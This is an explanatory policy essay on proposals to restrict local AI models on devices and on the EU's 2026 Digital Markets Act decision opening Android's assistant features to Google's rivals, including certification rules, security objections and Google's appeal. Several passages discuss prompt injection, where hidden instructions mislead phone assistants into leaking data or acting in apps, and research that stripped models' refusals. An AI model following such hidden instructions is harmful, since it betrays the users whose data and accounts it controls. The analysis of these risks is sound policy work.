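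That arithmetic is hard to single out because most of a language model's work is multiplying grids of numbers, which games, photo editors and scientific programs also do. In 2021 NVIDIA sold graphics cards that detected the calculation for mining the cryptocurrency Ethereum and ran it at about half speed, so that more cards would go to gamers. Within weeks NVIDIA accidentally released a driver that removed the limit from the first of these cards, and by 2022 miners' software could defeat it on most later ones. Singling out language models is harder, because developers constantly change how they run, while Ethereum mining was a single fixed calculation.

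Photocopiers are a more encouraging precedent for blocking models on a device, since many refuse to copy banknotes. They recognise a pattern that central banks print on the notes, and a forger who leaves it out makes a worse forgery. An identifying mark in a model's file would offer less protection, because someone could strip it out and the model would work just as well.

To enforce a ban, the operating system would have to control programs instead of files. It would run only approved apps, and every app that can load a model would have to check the model first. It would also have to block programming tools, because a short program is enough to run a model, and limit what web pages can calculate. The start-up software would have to be locked so that the owner couldn't install an operating system without these rules. An iPhone already meets several of these conditions, but a PC that met them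 all would be of little use to a programmer.

Even then, people could use older computers or rent a server in a country without the rule. Someone planning a serious attack would have good reason to go to that trouble. The restriction would mostly stop people who act on impulse, such as a teenager who wants fake nude pictures of a classmate. Such pictures do real harm, but an app store can remove apps built to make them without inspecting every model on every device.

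### What a restriction would cost

People often run a model locally because they are working with sensitive material, such as medical notes or papers from a legal dispute. A check on the device would need to examine their files and might report what it found, though it needn't send the material itself anywhere. Once such a check existed, a government could add other kinds of file to the list of what it looks for.

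The rule would also hinder safety researchers, who deliberately work with altered models. Arditi and colleagues, for example, had to remove models' refusals to find out how easily it could be done. An approved list could exempt researchers, but somebody would have to decide who counts as one, and independent researchers and students would probably find it hardest to qualify.

A list of approved models could harm competition more than any current limit does. Apple, Google and Microsoft all supply their own models, and they would be the obvious candidates to keep the list. A small developer might wait weeks for approval of each new version, while the platform owner's model came preinstalled on the phone. GrapheneOS's trouble with Google's certification shows how a security standard can exclude a secure product that doesn't fit the platform owner's arrangements. An independent body could keep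 the list instead, but it would have to review thousands of new and modified models.

A more basic objection to restricting local models is also that people who own a computer generally expect to decide what it calculates, and the law usually punishes what they do with the result. There are exceptions. For example, manufacturers limit a phone's radio so that its owner can't drown out other people's signals. But that limit covers one narrow function and directly protects people nearby, while a rule on local models would cover general-purpose computing and mostly affect harmless uses.

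On present evidence, the drawbacks of making devices check which models they run are much clearer than the benefit. Governments have more practical options. They can require developers to test a model for dangerous abilities before publishing its weights, and they can regulate the physical steps an attacker needs, such as ordering synthetic DNA. A testing rule needs only a fairly small number of developers to comply, while a device check has to work on billions of machines. Testing would still miss weights that someone steals or publishes from a country without such a law. Locked phones and PCs wouldn't reliably keep those weights from a determined attacker either, because the attacker could run them on an unlocked machine.

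## Who decides which assistants get deep access to a phone?

Google writes the security rules for Android apps and also makes Gemini, which competes with the assistants those rules restrict. Android's system for screen automation, for example, works only with an assistant that the phone's maker has preinstalled. That keeps a powerful tool away from malware, but also from ChatGPT and Claude, which people mostly install themselves. The rule may be sound security and still help Gemini, and outsiders can't tell how much Google was motivated by security and how much by helping Gemini.

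Other assistant makers can't easily work around the rule. Bruegel (2026), an economic think tank in Brussels, points out that people generally carry only one phone, so a company needs access to that phone to reach them. About 60% of mobile users in Europe have an Android device. On 16 July 2026, the European Commission, the EU's executive body, ordered Google to give rival assistants the same access to Android that Gemini has.

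### What the law requires

The order rests on the Digital Markets Act (DMA), an EU competition law for "gatekeepers", companies whose platforms other businesses rely on to reach customers. Android has been on the list of covered platforms since September 2023. Under Article 6(7), Google must let other developers use the hardware and software features that Android controls, free of charge and as effectively as Google's own services do. The same article lets Google protect the integrity of the system, but only with measures that are strictly necessary and proportionate and that Google can justify. Much of the dispute is about how far this exception goes.

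The article doesn't name any features, so the Commission used a specification procedure, in which it has six months to set out exactly what a company must do. It opened the procedure in January 2026 and asked for comments on draft measures in April, as described in its *Consultation on the proposed measures for interoperability with Google Android*.

The final measures are binding. But according to the European Commission's *Commission provides guidance to Google for AI interoperability on Android* (2026), this procedure doesn't determine whether Google has broken the law, so it can't end in a fine. If Google ignored the measures, the Commission could open a separate case and fine it up to 10% of its worldwide turnover.

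### The 11 features

The European Commission sorts the features into four groups. The last column shows where Google may require an assistant to be certified first.

| Group | Feature | What a rival assistant could do | Certification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invocation | Home button or navigation handle | Open when the user presses and holds it | No |
| Invocation | Always-on wake word | Respond to its own spoken name, even with the screen off | No |
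| Context | Centralised access to apps' data | Search what several apps have stored on the phone | Yes |
| Context | Context-aware intelligence | Offer help unprompted, such as a flight number during a call | Yes |
| Context | Ambient data | Receive live input from the microphone, camera, screen and speakers | No |
| Actions | Structured actions | Send a message or create a note through an app's declared functions | Yes |
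| Actions | Screen automation | Operate another app in a virtual window | Yes |
| Actions | System integration | Change settings such as brightness or Bluetooth | Yes |
| Resources | Built-in models | Use Gemini Nano | No |
| Resources | Its own models | Install and run a model on the phone | No |
| Resources | Background execution | Keep working while the user does something else | No |

Many everyday jobs require features from all four groups. To order someone's usual takeaway, an assistant has to hear the request, find out what "the usual" is, operate the delivery app and keep running when the user switches to something else. If Gemini could do all of this and a rival could do all but one part, most people would choose Gemini.

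The structured actions include some in Google's apps, such as Gmail, Calendar, Drive, Maps and Messages. In other companies' apps, an assistant can perform only the tasks that the app and the user have made available.

For every feature, Google must provide access on all Android devices, including those from other manufacturers, and can't pass the work on to those manufacturers. It can't add unnecessary steps for users or limit a feature to the default assistant. When Google gives its own services a new function within one of these features, it must give rivals the same function at the same time. Manufacturers can still choose which assistant to preinstall and charge for the position, so Gemini may remain the assistant that most buyers find on a new phone.

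The April draft had 13 features, and published counts of how many remain in the decision differ. Wolters Kluwer's *Keeping the Gate* (2026), a legal analysis of the decision, says that 12 remain and that the Commission dropped proactive suggestions. The Commission counts 11. It seems to have merged two of the original features into others, since it now describes proactive suggestions under context-aware intelligence and access to Google's own apps under structured actions. The analysis counts access to Google's apps separately.

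### Gemini Nano and rival models

Rivals will be able to use Gemini Nano on the same terms as Google's own services, including equal performance. This applies to models that are preinstalled on Android devices and that Google already offers to other developers. The Commission describes rivals as calling on these models, which Google can allow without handing over the weights.

Equal terms may change less than developers hope. AICore, the Android service that runs Gemini Nano, rejects requests from apps that aren't on the screen. Google must lift this limit for rivals only if its own assistant can use the model in the background. Otherwise the limit can stay, and the model will remain a poor fit for any company's agent.

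The feature for rivals' own models could make more difference. Google has to let those models run under the same hardware and background conditions as its own, and let several apps share one copy of a model, as they already can with Gemini Nano. Sharing wouldn't help on a cheap phone with too little memory for the model, and the decision doesn't require anything that a device's hardware can't do.

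The wording became looser between April and July. The draft would have let outside apps use the same privileged interfaces as AICore, or equivalent ones. According to Wolters Kluwer, the final text offers the same functions except those "available only to internal operating system components". If Google has much freedom to decide what counts as internal, it could keep useful functions for itself.

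### How certification will work

The five features that can require certification let an assistant see into other apps and act in them. This access makes them the most dangerous features to give to the wrong company and the most valuable to a competitor.

Google may set conditions for privacy, security and integrity, as long as they are objective and treat companies alike. It can't add commercial conditions, such as a share of the assistant's revenue. Wolters Kluwer describes the kinds of condition the decision allows:

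- The assistant must have "advanced reasoning capabilities" that let it interpret what the user wants and act on it.
- The developer must have hardened it against the main risks of AI agents.
- The developer must keep up with newly discovered weaknesses in AI systems, and have procedures for monitoring how well the assistant resists attack.

The reasoning requirement would stop a torch app from asking for screen automation. Services that don't use AI can apply through a separate process.

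A developer can apply to Google or an independent certifier, and must get an answer within four weeks. Google can temporarily suspend a certified assistant if it has a "consistent body of evidence" that the assistant's practices could cause serious and immediate harm to users. Developers can appeal, but to a body that Google appoints.

Four weeks is quick for a security review, but perhaps too slow for an assistant whose developer might replace the model or add a tool several times a year. If Google's terms require a new application after each change, a rival could always be a month behind Gemini. Without that requirement, the certificate could soon describe a version of the assistant that is no longer in use.

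Google has to write those terms next, and the Commission has set these deadlines:

| Date | What must happen by then |
|---|---|
| 1 February 2027 | Google publishes draft certification terms for comment |
| 1 May 2027 | Google publishes the final terms and starts accepting applications |
| 1 August 2027 | Google provides the features in Android 18, apart from simultaneous wake words |
| 1 August 2028 | Android 19 lets several assistants listen for their own wake words at once |

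The April draft had set deadlines in early 2027. Many people may have to wait beyond August 2027, because Android phones often get new versions late and some never get them.

### Google's objections

On the day of the decision, Google said in *The DMA should not undercut security & privacy for Europeans* that assistants could already use Android's capabilities safely because phone makers helped to vet them, and that the ruling would remove this safeguard. This is partly a defence of the existing commercial arrangement. A company can get deep access for its assistant by making a deal with a phone maker, but has no comparable route without one, however secure its product is.

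The fuller case came in August from the two Google employees who lead Android security. Kleidermacher and Liderman (2026), in *Balancing Interoperability and Security in the Age of AI*, welcome the certification process but argue that the decision leaves three gaps in it:

- Ambient data isn't among the five restricted features, so any app could ask for continuous access to the microphone, camera and screen.
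- Users must have a way to bypass certification and give even screen automation to an app that nobody has vetted.
- Independent certifiers could admit an app without oversight from Google or the phone's manufacturer.

The first objection is reasonable, because continuous access would be far more useful to a stalker or a spy than the access apps have now. Android apps can already ask to use the microphone and camera, but Android normally stops them from starting to record in the background. Kleidermacher and Liderman are less convincing when they call the access "hidden", because the Commission says that rivals get ambient data under the same conditions for user consent and awareness as Google. If Android clearly showed users when Gemini was listening, it could do the same for every other assistant.

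The bypass is also a weakness, because a scammer on the phone could talk a victim through it. The Commission's published explanation doesn't mention the bypass, and the risk depends heavily on how Google is allowed to design it. A delay like the 24-hour wait for apps from unverified developers would suit this case. But the decision forbids unnecessary friction, so Google would have to show that the delay was needed.

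The objection about certifiers is harder to assess because the accounts conflict. Wolters Kluwer says Google approves the certifiers and can revoke certification, while Kleidermacher and Liderman say Google must have the power to approve, suspend and revoke. Both could be partly right if Google chooses the certifiers but has no say in whether they accept a particular assistant.

Twelve outside security specialists signed the August post to support its call for closer consultation with security experts. Several work for testing and certification companies, which might earn money from stricter rules. Another works for NCC Group, which Google had hired to review Private AI Compute. The warnings may still be right, but these interests make the signatures weaker evidence than twelve disinterested opinions would be. Some of the harshest comments quoted in the post are about the April draft, which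 relied much more on users' consent than the final decision does.

### Which dangers come from the access itself?

A simple way to test the objections is to ask which dangers would remain if Gemini were the only assistant with deep access.

| Danger | Gemini alone | Many assistants |
|---|---|---|
| A hidden instruction misleads the assistant | Yes | Yes, and more often in those with weaker defences |
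| Malware exploits a bug in the assistant | Yes, on every phone that uses Gemini | More programs to attack, but fewer users for each |
| The assistant's maker misuses what it collects | Users depend on Google | Users depend on each company they let in |
| A scammer persuades someone to install a malicious assistant | Very unlikely, since nobody else can get this access | Yes, unless certification or a warning prevents it |
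| The platform owner uses its security rules to exclude rivals | Yes | Less likely, but possible through certification |

The risk of prompt injection comes mainly from an assistant's deep access to the phone, and Google acknowledges that Gemini is vulnerable too. A rival assistant might be safer or more dangerous than Gemini, depending on its defences. The risk is a good reason to limit what any assistant can do without the user's approval, but it doesn't show that only Google should have deep access.

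The same applies to an argument based on the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's law on the security of digital products. The testing company DEKRA, quoted by Kleidermacher and Liderman, sees a conflict between this law, which is meant to minimise a device's exposure to attack, and the DMA, which opens up powerful functions. But giving those functions to Gemini also increases a phone's exposure. If that increase is acceptable for Gemini, Google needs a reason specific to other companies for denying them the same access.

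Some vetting of assistants is justified because developers can be malicious. A criminal can't replace Gemini with a fake that has Gemini's access, but could publish a malicious assistant and ask for the same features. Google's complaints about ambient data and the bypass are better founded than its general warnings about agents.

Google also says that other companies don't have the same incentive to protect people's devices. That is plausible for an unknown developer who can disappear after a theft. The argument is much weaker for a company such as OpenAI or Anthropic, which would lose customers after a serious breach. Google also has a conflict of interest, since a strict rule can protect Gemini's market share as well as users.

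### Does certification give control back to Google?

Critics on the other side think the Commission has conceded too much. Wolters Kluwer argues that a rival can't match Gemini's most useful functions until it passes a process that Google designs. There is no agreed way to measure conditions such as being adequately hardened, so Google will have to define them, and the Commission will need people to review Google's judgements one by one.

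Kleidermacher and Liderman, on Google's side, make a similar point for a different purpose. They observe that the European standards body ETSI released its standard for securing AI models and systems only in December 2025, and that the standard doesn't yet address threats specific to agents. Without a settled standard, a certifier can accept or reject almost anyone, depending on how strict it is.

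Certifiers could reduce the problem by testing Gemini too and publishing the results. If Gemini failed a condition, Google would have trouble calling that condition essential for other assistants. Even a fixed set of attacks would let outsiders compare assistants, though it wouldn't be enough on its own, because agents that resist known attacks often fail against new ones.

### The contrast with Apple

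The Commission took a firmer line with Apple in a March 2025 decision, also under Article 6(7), on how iPhones work with other companies' devices, such as watches and headphones. According to Wolters Kluwer, the Commission said that a gatekeeper can't have discretion over which outside companies benefit. It rejected trust as a test because only the gatekeeper could judge whether a company met it. It also said that lawmakers had considered making cybersecurity and data protection grounds for refusing access, but had settled on integrity alone.

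Many of the conditions for Android assistants seem to be about whether the developer can be trusted, such as whether it keeps up with new threats and has good procedures. Google may also take privacy and security into account.

The analysis suggests that the Commission now sees agents as a different kind of risk from headphones, which seems reasonable. Headphones with bad software might leak a conversation, but they can't read an email from a stranger and then order something through a shopping app. But the law's wording is the same in both cases, so Apple could now ask for a similar certification process, and Google's rivals can quote the earlier decision against the new one.

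The Apple decision was also easier to check. Wolters Kluwer's *All for One and One for None*, an earlier analysis of the Android draft, notes that the Commission gave Apple figures for the delay and capacity of a wireless connection. The Android draft listed the components needed for wake words but gave no comparable performance figures.

The final version is even less specific about how Google should provide some features. For example, the draft required Google to create or open a programming interface for developers to register the sound of their wake words, while the final text requires only that developers be able to register it. A developer can test a documented interface directly, but testing a general promise of equality requires measuring an assistant's performance and comparing it with Gemini's. But the looser wording also lets Google improve the design without asking the Commission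 to amend the decision.

Outsiders will also see fewer of Google's progress reports. The draft required public versions of several kinds of report, including monthly ones. Now Google must routinely supply a publishable version of only the final report on each feature, though the Commission can ask for publishable versions of the others. Developers will have less information to help them notice problems early, so the Commission will have to find more of them itself.

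### Apple's alternative

The Android decision doesn't bind Apple, but Article 6(7) also applies to iPhones. In its comments on the April draft, Apple (2026) warned that the measures would expose users to prompt injection, spying and fraud, and that consent screens couldn't protect people from apps with so many interacting permissions. Research on how people respond to permission prompts supports Apple's point about consent. The Commission added certification after Apple submitted its comments.

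Apple also objected to the measures on wake words. A low-power chip can listen for a particular sound and wake the main processor when it detects a likely match. Under the draft, an app would have checked whether the match was real and decided how long to keep recording. Apple said this would increase accidental recordings and battery use, and that the operating system should control when recording stops. More assistants listening at once would create more chances for a mistake, which may partly explain why the Commission allowed an extra year for that feature.

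Apple overstated some of its points. Google already lets other developers use Gemini Nano, but Apple complained that Google would have to give competitors its on-device models for free after spending billions of dollars to develop them. Apple had a better point about misuse, because the draft didn't seem to let Google cut off a developer who used those models to make, for example, fake nude pictures.

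Apple's own proposal is a trusted agent inside the operating system. A rival assistant would ask this agent to find a booking or send a message, for example, and the agent would decide what data to release and which actions matched the user's request. The rival could have the same wake word and buttons as the platform's assistant without seeing the user's data directly.

This could be safer than giving a dozen companies access to the screen. The system's agent could refuse to send tax records to a stranger even if a hidden instruction had misled the rival assistant. But the agent would also be a model that an attacker could mislead, and it would have access to every job that customers gave to competitors. Those competitors would be limited to requests the agent could process. For the arrangement to be fair, Siri or Gemini would have to make requests through the same agent. In its summary,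 Apple promises rivals equal access to buttons and screen elements, but not to data.

EPICENTER's *The DMA Compliance Trap* (2026), a policy briefing published before the final decision, proposed something closer to what the Commission adopted. Every app would get ordinary access, while deep system access would require certification under the Cyber Resilience Act. The test for deep access would then come from a public law instead of Google's terms, though certifiers would still need a way to judge agents.

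### Will anyone use the new access?

The decision can require Google to open a feature to rivals, but it can't make those rivals build anything with it. Daring Fireball's *European Commission* (2026) says the most likely result is that no major assistant will support the new interfaces, because they will exist only on Android and only in the EU. It compares them with the interfaces Apple built so that companies could release their own browser engines on iPhones, which no company has done.

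The comparison is useful but probably too pessimistic. A browser engine is an enormous program to adapt and maintain for one region. An assistant that already works through apps' declared functions or by reading screens would need much less new work. OpenAI was willing to build a Messages plugin for the Mac without a special interface from Apple. The cost of certification could still deter developers, especially the small European companies that the Commission hopes will benefit.

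Google could also equalize access by withdrawing functions from Gemini. Daring Fireball calls this the easiest way for Google to comply, since the law requires equal access but doesn't require Google to offer an integrated assistant. Withdrawing functions would make Google somewhat less appealing to European users, so the option may be more useful as a bargaining threat than as an actual plan.

According to Daring Fireball, Apple isn't releasing Siri AI in the EU with iOS 27 because it expects regulators to find that the assistant breaks the DMA. iPhone owners there therefore can't use Siri's new ability to act in other apps, and rival assistants haven't gained that ability either. Users have less choice as a result, which supporters of the DMA can blame on Apple for refusing to share and opponents can blame on the law.

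The Open Markets Institute, an anti-monopoly campaign group, welcomed the Android decision and said that Europeans would otherwise be locked into Gemini as their only system-level assistant. This is slightly overstated, because some manufacturers already integrate other assistants. But those deals depend on the manufacturer, and the decision lets the phone's owner choose a different assistant.

### Google's appeal

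On 29 September 2026, Google said that it had appealed against both the Android decision and a separate order to share search data. The case is before the EU's General Court in Luxembourg, according to *Google is pushing back against opening up Android AI and Search* (Sood, 2026). *Google appeals against EU order to share data* (Hürriyet Daily News) quotes Oliver Bethell, a senior competition director at Google, as saying that the Android measures would "weaken vital security protections". He also warned of "irreversible harm", but he was referring to people's search histories, not assistants.

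An appeal doesn't automatically suspend a Commission decision. Unless the judges order a pause, Google still has to publish its draft certification terms by 1 February, and the main deadline could pass before the court rules.

ITIF's *Comments to the European Commission Regarding Its Proposed Measures for Interoperability* (2026), from an American technology think tank, objects that the Commission is trying to promote competition in AI services, which are a separate market from the operating system that the DMA covers. That objection seems weak, since Article 6(7) exists to help other products that depend on an operating system. Apple argues more narrowly that the article covers only existing features that a gatekeeper's own separate services use, so the Commission can't order new ones. The court might accept this argument for some features and still uphold the Commission's requirements for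 the rest.

### Rules in other countries

The main US case concerns search. A federal court ordered Google in 2025 to share some search data with competitors, and Google is appealing, according to heise online's *Google fights monopoly ruling*. The court also barred exclusive deals to distribute Gemini. This makes it easier for a phone maker to preinstall a rival, but it doesn't give user-installed assistants the right to operate other apps. The US government has criticised the EU's digital rules as discriminatory and proposed trade retaliation, so the Commission may face pressure over the decision for reasons that have little to do with phone security.

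A UK law could create a similar duty. In October 2025, the Competition and Markets Authority gave Apple and Google "strategic market status" in mobile platforms, which lets the regulator set rules for how each company treats other developers.

Japan has gone further with a smartphone competition law that took full effect in December 2025. It requires Apple and Google to let other companies use operating-system functions with performance equal to their own. The law explicitly accepts cybersecurity, privacy and the protection of young people as possible reasons for a restriction, unlike Article 6(7) as the Commission read it in the Apple case. Apple has since let iPhone owners in Japan use the side button to open another company's voice assistant instead of Siri, but this doesn't let the assistant act in other apps.
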